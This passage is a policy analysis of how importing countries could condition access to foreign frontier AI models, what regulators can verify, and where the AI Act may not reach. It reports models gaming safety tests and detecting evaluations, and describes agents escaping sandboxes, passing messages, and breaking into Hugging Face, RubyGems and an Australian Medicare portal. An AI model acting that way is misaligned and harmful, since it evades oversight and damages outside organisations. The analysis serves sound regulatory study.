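- The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state oversees aviation safety. The FAA makes its own assessments and can restrict a country's airlines. Between May 2021 and September 2023, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States because the FAA had downgraded Mexico's regulator.
- The International Maritime Organization audits states on shipping safety. It can't punish anyone, but other countries' ports may turn away or detain ships from a state that falls short, or subject them to costly inspections.
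- The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks elsewhere then scrutinise business with those countries, which makes trade and borrowing more expensive.

All three have disciplined governments without an international police force, and the AI proposal adds a safeguard against defection. To keep its own certificate, a country would have to write the import ban into its law, so a member that failed to enforce the ban against an uncertified country would risk exclusion itself. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual enforcement problem, because members would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

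But in aviation, shipping and finance, the countries with the largest markets mostly discipline smaller ones. When the FAA restricted Mexican airlines, American passengers could fly with other airlines. In frontier AI, US government oversight matters most, and American companies make the products that importers least want to lose.

If the United States joined and China did not, members would block hosted Chinese models and buy American ones. Few would be tempted to cheat, except firms that kept using Chinese open-weight models they had already downloaded. The regime would also give the United States a reason to maintain proper oversight at home, because American companies would lose their foreign customers if the country lost its certificate.

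If the United States stayed out, each member would have to give up the best models and, on a strict reading, also any software, designs and machines made with their help. Customs officers couldn't recognise such goods. Trager and colleagues note that where certified and uncertified products look the same, regulators need records of every step in the supply chain, as they keep for sustainable timber. The researchers think similar safeguards are possible for digital goods, but AI now writes a large share of commercial software, and few companies could say which model wrote which line. A member that defected would lose access to the other members' markets, but it would regain American models and keep its American trade, so most governments would probably defect.

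The second case is closer to the present. Kommersant reports that President Trump has said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group if a wide agreement isn't possible, partly because a functioning group gives outsiders a reason to negotiate. That might help with a later American administration, but it doesn't do much for an importer that wants to set a condition on the models available now.

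The WTO dispute over shrimp and sea turtles is a close parallel, because the United States admitted shrimp only from countries it had certified as protecting the turtles. The Appellate Body objected partly because the law shut out shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets by boats from uncertified countries. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that recognised foreign programmes comparable in effectiveness to the American one. By the same reasoning, an AI regime would be easier to defend legally if it let a careful developer in an uncertified country show that its own models meet the standard. But that exception would weaken the pressure the regime is meant to put on the developer's government.

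### Pooling markets

A less ambitious plan would skip certifying governments and have several importers adopt the same condition at once. This could work for the illustrative developer with €50 billion in revenue. The training rule would cost it €350 million a year, so it would leave a single country that provided 1 percent of its revenue and €250 million in yearly profit. If two such countries adopted the rule together, leaving both would forfeit €500 million a year, and complying would cost less. The developer would break even if the participating countries provided 1.4 percent of its revenue, a share that a handful of middle-sized economies could reach together.

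Each member of the coalition still has two reasons to drop out. If the developer changes the model for everyone, a country outside the coalition gets the safer model too, without having risked losing the service. If the developer refuses to comply, the first member to abandon the rule gets the model while the rest wait. Uppsala University (2026) describes the underlying fear that limiting the use of foreign frontier AI could leave a country irreversibly behind, economically and militarily.

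A coalition therefore needs a larger combined market than the break-even point requires. If exactly two of the 1 percent countries take part, one defection ends the arrangement, so the developer has good reason to wait for one. If five take part, three can leave and the developer will still comply. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to real cases and weakens the case for small coalitions of like-minded governments.

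A treaty can provide that its rules take effect only when enough countries have ratified it, so that no country has to go first. But the international convention on ships' ballast water, which needed ratification by 30 states with 35 percent of the world's merchant tonnage, was adopted in 2004 and didn't take effect until 2017. Several generations of frontier models would be released in that time. A threshold also doesn't stop members from leaving later. EU member states have given up the power to drop the AI Act individually, and a court holds them to it. Other blocs could write the market access condition into an existing trade agreement, so that a country that leaves the AI arrangement also loses its tariff preferences.

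Another proposal, from Uppsala University, is for mid-sized economies to pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models of their own. Members would be less tempted to defect because they would have these models to switch to. Leicht, who thinks it is already too late to catch up, would presumably consider the project a waste of money. To be useful in bargaining, a pooled model would have to be good enough for firms to manage with for a few months, though it wouldn't need to match the best American one.

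### Standards by vote

Importers outnumber exporters in bodies where each country has one vote, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose voting members are national standards bodies. An ISO draft becomes an international standard if at least two-thirds of the countries actively participating in the committee approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. An ISO standard for testing dangerous capabilities would give importers some legal protection under the TBT Agreement and a common basis for recognising one another's test results.

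Votes don't bind anyone, however. In 2012 the international food standards body, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, voted 69 to 67 to adopt limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner. The EU and China, which had opposed the limits, kept their bans on the drug. The United States, a large pork exporter, had also wanted the limits adopted, so a forum with equal votes doesn't reliably favour importers.

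Expertise may matter more than votes in setting AI standards. Trager and colleagues observe that a small number of private organisations hold most of the knowledge needed to write them. Developers' employees can join national delegations, and a standards body in a country without evaluators will struggle to contradict them. Committees also tend to take about three years to produce a standard, so importers would do better to seek standards for how to run and report tests, which should go out of date slowly, than standards for what score a model may reach.

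A country can easily defect by voting for a standard and then not adopting it, but this is fairly harmless. If half the countries ignore a test method, the other half can still exchange results, which is more than they can do today.

### The Paris Call

The nearest thing to a coalition for frontier AI safety is the Paris Call, which President Macron launched on 9 November 2026. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including hacking, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and build a shared public repository of testing tools, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). These are sensible first steps toward recognizing tests done abroad.

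*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as the six signatory countries. The Dutch government's list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The lists may differ only because of timing, since the Call is open to new signatories (Anadolu Agency, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google, Meta and China did not. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign.

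The developers' promises carry many conditions. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which seems to require little beyond what they already do. They also promise to keep the means to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, a commitment that no importer has managed to secure by law. The signatories commit in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for incidents, but they set no deadlines and say only that they see value in "exploring" a joint mechanism.

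The French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. As a coalition of importers, it has a more basic gap, which is that no country promises to act against a developer that breaks its commitments. Since no member has imposed a condition on developers, there is none for members to defect from. For the same reason, a developer loses little by signing, and Google and Meta lose nothing in these nine markets by not signing.

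The Call could have more force than its critics think, because its signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. Britain, Canada, France and Japan belong to the evaluators' network. If they recognised a common test and each made it a condition of sale, OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to refuse a standard of the kind they had agreed to follow. The condition would also apply to Google and Meta.

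## What can a regulator verify about a model built in another country?

If Britain, Canada, France and Japan made a common test a condition of sale, their regulators would have to determine whether a model had passed and whether customers then received the same model. A regulator in an importing country usually starts with the same access as any customer. With that access, it can check much of what a chatbot refuses to do, but it can't rule out a dangerous capability and can learn almost nothing about how well the developer guards its weights.

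### Counting failures in a chatbot's answers

An official can use black-box testing to check whether Grok still undresses people in photographs. The official opens an account, uploads test photographs with the kind of request that caused the scandal, and counts how often the chatbot complies. If the rule allows no failures, one is enough to show a breach. A run with no failures is harder to interpret, because the chatbot might have complied with the next request.

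If a service fails at an unknown rate p and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that the service fails on less than one in a hundred requests of the kind tested. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million trials if none fail, or about 4.7 million if one does.

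The right bound depends on the harm. Someone who wants help with a weapon may need only one success and can keep trying. If the filter fails once in a thousand requests, a user who sends a thousand independent requests has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once.

Asking a model three million short questions at one cent each would cost $30,000, which most regulators could afford. Three million long tasks for an AI agent at $5 each would cost $15 million. Marking the answers is harder than paying for them. Nobody can read three million answers, so another model has to mark most of them. If the marking model overlooks one failure in five, finding no failures in three million trials rules out only failure rates above about 1.25 in a million. If it wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, officials have about 3,000 answers to check by hand.

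The bound also holds only for the kind of input that the testers sent. Three million clean trials in English give very little evidence about how the model will handle the same request in Swahili or disguised as a film script. People who want to get past a filter look for inputs that testers didn't try. Importing countries have an advantage here because their officials know the local languages and forms of abuse better than a developer in California does.

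Test conditions can also make a model look less safe than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, covers long tasks in which an AI agent meets an obstacle such as a warning or restriction. All six models examined did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. A regulator that relied on such tests would have judged those models too harshly, but the error could go the other way for other models.

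A developer could also recognise the regulator's account and apply a stricter filter to it. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Outside researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. A regulator can likewise test a model through ordinary accounts, opened by different people and paid for in ordinary ways.

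### Is the model on sale the one that passed?

A test result is no longer reliable if the developer later changes the model by retraining it, compressing it to save money, or rewriting its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation). Developers typically offer numbered versions, and customers assume that the model behind each number stays the same. But third parties rarely check this, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025).

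A model's behavior can also change by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) mentions faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The faults went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16 percent of requests to one model. A foreign regulator that relied on the developer to report changes would have learned of them no sooner than the developer did.

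*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) showed that outsiders can often detect a change to a model from its outputs alone. A language model gives varied answers to the same prompt, so a single different answer doesn't prove a change, and the comparison has to be statistical. The test used 25 prompts, each the opening of a Wikipedia passage in one of five languages. For each prompt, it compared about ten continuations from the service with ten from a reference copy of the model. Each continuation was up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

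The method counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two answers from the reference copy match at 12 positions on average, as do two answers from the service, but an answer from one matches an answer from the other at only 9. The score is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the two models were identical, it would be close to zero. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the score is at least 6.

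Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models that they had altered themselves, for example by compressing the weights or adding a hidden watermark to the text. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the median detection rate was 77.4 percent, though the test did much worse on the mildest compression. It detected almost every swap of one model for another, but only about three-quarters of swaps between some closely related models in Meta's Llama family. It also detected light retraining on computer code more than half the time, although the prompts had nothing to do with code. A regulator may therefore be able to detect retraining without knowing its purpose.

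"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial services from nine companies selling access to four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, some by as much as a completely different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Co-author Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its services passed. The paper discloses this connection. Its code is public, so a regulator can repeat the work.

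Newer methods are more sensitive and cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes one that can detect a single step of extra training, but it needs the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, which only some services provide. Chauvin and colleagues use the text alone. They look for prompts on which two next words are almost exactly tied, because a tiny change in the model's weights can then change the answer. They send random prompts three times each at the lowest randomness setting and keep those that produce more than one answer. For most commercial services, they found enough such prompts with fewer than 1,500 requests. Monitoring with these prompts costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods, and the team has tried it on 131 services.

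At these prices a regulator could check every frontier model weekly. With a 5 percent false alarm rate, weekly checks would raise two or three false alarms per model each year, so officials would need to repeat a test before accusing anyone.

The harder problem is that honest providers also change how they run their models. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese developer StepFun, applied six existing identity tests to one open-weight model. It ran the model in nine settings that a provider might legitimately use, such as with reasoning on or off or with a different system prompt. Every test wrongly flagged an honest service in at least one setting, and three rejected every honest service that had switched reasoning off.

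Collecting more answers made false accusations more frequent. One solution is to list the permitted settings in advance, collect reference answers for each, and reject the provider's claim only if no single setting explains all the evidence. For one model, the measured rate of false accusations against honest services then fell from 68.6 percent to 1.4 percent.

Lu and colleagues name regulators among the possible users of such a test. Unlike ordinary customers, a regulator can make the list of settings and advance notice of any change conditions of sale. Without the list, it would have to guess which differences have a harmless explanation.

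The regulator also needs a reference to compare the model's answers with. For an open-weight model, it can run the published weights itself. For closed models, Lu and colleagues use the developer's own service as the reference. This can expose a reseller that substitutes a cheaper model, but not a developer that alters its own model. To detect such changes, the regulator would have to record reference answers while its laboratory was testing the model and keep the prompts secret. The prompts should also look like normal traffic. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could spot specially constructed queries and send only those to the genuine model.

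The same comparison can reveal regional variants. A regulator in Nairobi could open one account in Kenya and another in Germany, send the same prompts from both and compare the answers. A significant difference would show that the developer treats the two markets differently, but not which version is safer.

Output comparisons fail when a laboratory tests a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, as it ideally would when checking whether the model can help someone make biological weapons. That version answers differently from the one on sale even if both began with the same weights, so a statistical test would classify them as different models. To link the two versions, the regulator needs the developer's records or a technical proof of which weights the servers are running.

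### What each kind of access can establish

Black-box access makes it much easier to prove that a model has a dangerous capability than to prove that it lacks one. If the model correctly guides a tester through a hazardous laboratory procedure, that proves the capability. If it answers badly, the tester may have asked clumsily or left out a tool that a skilled user would have added. If it refuses, the weights may still contain the knowledge. Running more trials doesn't solve this, because the 3/n rule only bounds how often a given kind of request succeeds, and a regulator worried about weapons wants to know the best result a determined expert could get.

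The developer can make black-box tests far more informative by providing a version of the model without refusals and filters, but some regulators lack the skill to use it well. The Commission has a legal right to evaluate models but few evaluators, and it seems to be bringing in outside expertise. FAR.AI, a research organisation, leads a consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Rival developers already have the skill. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed this year to stress-test each other's public models. An importing jurisdiction that used such results would be trusting one American company's judgement of another.

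Evaluators who have the weights can do more. They can train the refusals away, or give the model a few examples of a task to see whether it recovers a skill that earlier training suppressed. They can run as many tests as their computers allow without the developer watching. They can also study the model's internal activity, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, for signs that it is treating a situation as a test. This last method is still immature, so finding no such signs is only weak evidence that the model isn't doing so.

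Regulators can examine open-weight models without anyone's permission. The EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European systems, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). An importer can therefore examine an open-weight Chinese model more thoroughly than a closed American one.

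Developers of closed models have good reason not to give regulators the weights. Another copy could be stolen, so asking for one weakens the security that the regulator wants the developer to maintain. Evaluators could work on the developer's own computers instead, but the developer could then see which tests they run and how far they get.

A regulator can use documents and staff interviews to establish what the developer did and believed, including what went into the training data, which internal versions it tested, and how it scored the results. The scoring can decide whether a model passes. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's published report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task.

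Suppose that, in a hypothetical test, a model solves 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 30 and fails 30. Its score is 40 percent if refusals count as failures, 57 percent if they are left out, and 70 percent if they count as successes, as in OpenAI's method. If the legal limit were 50 percent, the choice of method would decide whether the model could be sold. OpenAI chose the cautious method and disclosed it. Another developer could choose a different method and report a lower score, which would make its model look safer.

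Martino Lena objects that the EU's Code of Practice lets developers decide which of these choices to explain. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers make such judgements, so that they must explain each one and outsiders can compare the answers. This would also make the files more useful to other importing jurisdictions, but a regulator would still need logs, interviews or its own tests to detect a false file.

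### When the model recognises the test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. That assumption has become less safe during 2026. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising evaluations to doing so nearly as often as American ones within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models for which the lab Neo Research found this.

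A model's ability to recognise a test can distort the results if the model then behaves differently. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single task.

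If a regulator had set a 10 percent limit on cheating in this task, Fable 5.2 would pass when it knew about the test and fail badly when it didn't. Fable 5.1 would fail either way. Fable 5.2 cheats less than Fable 5.1 even without the hint, but most of the apparent gain comes from the hint. A pass mark could therefore favour models that are better at spotting tests.

OpenAI's models seem to respond to something slightly different, the purpose of the test. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score, but telling it the test's correct or incorrect purpose changed the score substantially, in opposite directions. A model can sometimes infer the purpose without being told, or may have learned it from descriptions of the test in its training data. This complicates the plan by signatories of the Paris Call to create a public repository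 of testing tools. Governments can safely share testing methods, but they should probably keep the questions private.

A model's ability to recognize tests also undermines the 3/n rule. If the model identifies all three million trials as tests, a run without failures bounds its failure rate only in situations it takes for tests. More trials of the same kind would not extend that bound to other situations.

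Evidence from ordinary use is the best remedy, and an importing jurisdiction can collect some of it alone. A local bank that uses a foreign model through an API can keep records of requests and answers, and the bank's regulator can require it to report failures. But most records of consumer chatbots are on the developer's servers, and reading them would raise privacy problems.

### Audits and resident inspectors

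An importer sees developer practices from outside only when they fail in public, as when OpenAI's models interacted with RubyGems in May 2026.

Outside auditors visit for a limited time, check the company's policies against its logs, interview staff and may try to break in. A good audit shows that the controls existed at that time and worked in the cases the auditors sampled. Security audits are routine in the technology industry, and their cost is trivial for a frontier developer. An audit that simulates an attack by a foreign intelligence service costs much more than one that checks paperwork. Audits of how a developer tests a model or uses it internally are less mature because auditors have no agreed standard to check against.

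An importing jurisdiction can make on-site inspection a condition of sale, even though it can't force its way into a developer's offices abroad. American law already does this with medicines. If a foreign factory delays or refuses an FDA inspection, the agency can keep the factory's drugs out of the country. The same rule for AI would work only if the developer wants to keep selling in that jurisdiction.

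Resident inspectors stay on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two at each nuclear power plant and normally moves them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the company. Resident inspectors at an AI company could see what happens between audits, including how staff use a model internally before its release and whether they report incidents.

In October 2026, Hungary published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. The team would join while a developer was still building and testing a model, assess the risks, and, if necessary, slow or stop the development of a model it judged dangerous, according to *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026), a report on remarks by Hungary's technology minister. The minister, Zoltán Tanács, said that developers' voluntary promises were not enough and that Europe would be more effective acting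 together than country by country.

The proposed inspections could be made a condition of sale, as inspections are for medicines. The power to stop development would be much harder to obtain. Under Article 93 the Commission can ask a company to take a model off the EU market, which is very different from halting a training run in Texas. A developer that accepted inspectors to sell in Europe might well refuse to give them a veto over products it sells elsewhere.

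Resident inspection would also take staff that regulators lack. Placing four inspectors at each of six developers would require 24 people, two-thirds as many as the AI Office's evaluation unit had when the office's powers took effect. A small importing country couldn't manage this alone, although several countries could share a team.

Anthropic may create a voluntary version sooner. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators a few days after the company denied Britain's AI Security Institute early access to Mythos 5.1. Martino Lena notes the contrast and concludes that regulators shouldn't have to depend on a company's good faith. If the evaluators report only to Anthropic, a foreign regulator would still be relying on what the company chose to pass on.

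### Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs

Hardware attestation could spare inspectors some of this work. A chip uses a secret key built in by its manufacturer to sign a statement of which software it has loaded. The statement can include a hash of the model's weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. If the developer's servers attest to the same hash as the weights a laboratory tested, the regulator knows that those servers run the tested model. This would connect the laboratory's version with the one on sale, provided the laboratory also recorded how the two differ.

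Attestation, which lets a machine show what software it is running, is already on the market. Nvidia's data-centre chips have offered it since the H100, usually with a modest loss of speed. Apple has used it since 2024 in the servers that handle some iPhone requests, and iPhones send data only to servers that can show they run approved software. To use attestation, a frontier developer would have to adapt its whole system for serving customers, and importing jurisdictions have not so far required this.

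Attestation has a particular weakness for regulators, because the party under suspicion owns the machines. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere described TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract secret keys and fake attestations using equipment costing less than $1,000. The chip's manufacturer is usually American too, so a regulator that suspected pressure from Washington would have to trust another American company. Attestation also covers only the machines that report, so it can't rule out other copies of the weights elsewhere.

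A developer can prove cryptographically which model produced an answer, without the regulator having to trust a chip. The developer publishes a commitment that fixes its model's weights, then proves mathematically that a given answer came from those weights, revealing nothing else about the model. But producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. By 2024, a system called zkLLM could produce a proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Frontier models are much larger and answer enormous numbers of requests.

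A regulator could ask for proofs of only a few answers, chosen at random after the developer has committed to all of them. Because the developer wouldn't know in advance which answers the regulator would pick, substituting a different model often would be risky. This was still a research technique in 2026. Lu and colleagues treat both attestation and verifiable inference as unavailable to ordinary users, because both need the provider to cooperate.

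Proofs of training would let a regulator check other things, such as whether the developer removed the pathogen data that a training rule prohibits. In the simplest scheme, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. A verifier picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training and checks that the resulting weights nearly match the next saved copy. Repeating 1 percent of a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk, so only a verifier with a large cluster could do it.

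Repeating randomly chosen stretches of a training run is better at catching extensive cheating than a small deception. If a developer divided the run into 1,000 stretches and falsified 100 of them, a verifier that repeated ten would have about a 65 percent chance of catching at least one. If only one were falsified, the chance would fall to 1 percent, yet a short burst of training may be enough to add a dangerous skill. The verifier would also need the weights and the data. Purely mathematical proofs of training avoid that need, but no regulator could rely on them for a frontier model in 2026. A 2024 system needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with only 10 million parameters.

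Inspectors, attestation and proofs all require access that an importing jurisdiction can't obtain on its own, though it can refuse the sale if access is denied. The table separates these methods from the evidence that a regulator can gather alone.

| Property | Evidence needed | Can an importer get it without the developer's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs** | | |
| The service refuses a given kind of request | Many varied trials through ordinary accounts | Yes, down to a failure rate of about 3/n for the inputs tried |
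| The model on sale hasn't changed since the test | Reference answers from the test and regular comparisons | Mostly; it can detect a change but may not know the reason |
| Customers in two countries get the same service | Comparison of answers through accounts in both | Mostly |
| **The model** | | |
| The model has a dangerous capability | One convincing demonstration | Often, unless filters hide it |
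| The model lacks a dangerous capability | Tests without refusals, retraining of the weights, training records | Not for closed models; partly for open-weight models |
| The model behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test | Records of real use, internal activity | Partly, from local firms' records |
| The servers run the weights that the laboratory tested | Hardware attestation or a proof of inference | No |
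| **The developer** | | |
| Training followed the rules | Training records and repeated samples of the run | No |
| The weights are safe from theft | Audits, attempted break-ins, resident inspectors | No |
| The developer reports every serious incident | Internal logs, interviews, reports from victims | Only for incidents that others notice |
| Staff follow the rules when they use a model internally | Resident inspectors, internal logs | No |

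## Which safety risks do market access conditions fail to reach?

An importing jurisdiction can demand test results, inspections or cryptographic proofs only from a developer that wants to sell it a model. Developers also run models they don't sell, and during 2026 several of these models got into other organisations' computers while their developers were training or testing them. A sales ban doesn't stop a developer from running a model in its own data centre, and it does little about a model whose weights anyone can already download.

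### Break-ins during training and testing

The most serious known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which AI agents must exploit a software flaw and bring back a hidden code. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got out through a shared service for installing software, which they also used to leave one another messages. Some then searched Hugging Face for solutions. They found login credentials that users had exposed online and combined them with previously unknown flaws to take over servers. The agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

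An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also reproduced one of the exploits and copied private test data. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the internet. On-call staff looked at another alert on 27 June and let the tests continue. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI connected its models to it.

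The RubyGems incident happened first but took longer to come to light. On 12 May the registry's security team reported an attack involving hundreds of software packages and paused new registrations. Four months later, three outside researchers traced it to OpenAI's agents, partly because many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) reports that some packages also tried to steal access keys. According to *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (Euractiv, 2026), OpenAI said that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. The article adds that the AI Act doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

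After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that three Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, starting in April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. One model published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls the cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. That description seems fair for the model that stopped once it recognised a real target, but less so for Opus 4.7, which recognised one and carried on. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a hacking test, partly by guessing credentials.

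The Australian case is the clearest example of harm across a border, and it began with a research task rather than a hacking test. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, working without the safeguards of the public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get into one Australian health agency's data, it broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not email the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it a day and a half later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

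An Australian ban on the model would have changed none of this, because nobody was offering it in Australia. The agent could reach the portal over the internet from wherever OpenAI was running the agent. A better-protected portal or a better-contained agent would have helped, but Australia controlled only the portal.

### Does the EU AI Act cover a model that nobody can buy?

The AI Act's duties on frontier models apply only once a company places a model on the market, which Article 3 defines as first supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". On the ordinary meaning of those words, OpenAI's research model was never placed on the market. Article 2 supports this reading because it covers AI systems that a company puts into service, even for its own use, but covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and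 development before that point. The Next Web concludes that the duty to report serious incidents does not cover the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Recital 97 exempts a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, unless the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines therefore count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to such a service or affects the rights of people in the EU. Another firm, Weil, advises that the Act generally doesn't apply to internal use, subject to the same two conditions. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies against assuming that whatever stays in-house is out of scope. The lawyers disagree less than their headlines suggest, since whether the Act applies depends on the two conditions.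 An internal agent that maintains ChatGPT's code could well be essential to a service. An agent that breaks into a server and reads Europeans' personal data arguably affects their rights. The Medicare breach would meet neither condition, even if the agent had found patient records, because the patients were Australian.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues for a much wider reading of the Act. Developers usually connect a model to code, files and computing power, which creates an AI system. If a company's staff in the EU use that system, the company has put it into service. Under recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. The duties on general-purpose models would therefore apply to many internal models,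 even if the developer never sells them. Pistillo adds that a narrower reading would oddly cover a company's internal use of weak, specialised models while exempting its strongest general ones.

The argument's weak step is its reliance on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but do not let them override the articles, and Article 2 does not include models in its phrase about putting into service. Pistillo accepts that the question remains open.

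The Act has a separate exemption for models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. This matters because developers increasingly use their strongest internal models to build the next ones. Pistillo compares the wording with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes controlled laboratory research on less than a tonne of a substance a year from research aimed at a product, such as scaling up production. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to study deception, but not a powerful agent that helps design the company's next commercial model. Models can be available internally long before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

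Even Pistillo leaves testing before internal deployment outside the Act, and the Hugging Face break-in seems to have happened during that kind of test. The testing exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as tests that a company runs outside the laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI had not planned to test anything on Hugging Face's servers. Uuk told MLex (2026) that nobody should read the Act as creating "a regulatory black hole" whenever an experimental agent escapes. That is a good reason to amend an unclear law, but a court would still have to find the duty in the text.

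The Commission told MLex that internal use, including the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". Lagodinsky said the Act needs updating if it doesn't cover such models.

The Commission's view is that the safety duties start with the main training run, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's guide *Generally Speaking* (2025) also reports. That approach works for a model that later goes on sale, because the developer must have managed its risks throughout training. Pistillo treats when the duties start as a separate question from whether the Act covers a model that stays in-house. During training, a regulator may not know whether the model will be released, and the developer may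 not have decided. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts disagree about whether the AI Office can use its powers on an unreleased model. Gori thinks the difficulty is built into the Act because it is product law, which starts from the idea of a product entering a market.

An incident may fall under the EU AI Act only because a commercial model was involved. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that the Act may not require reports of future ones. The duty to report that break-in is easier to defend because GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, was involved. If the internal model had acted alone, the Commission would first have had to establish that the Act covered it.

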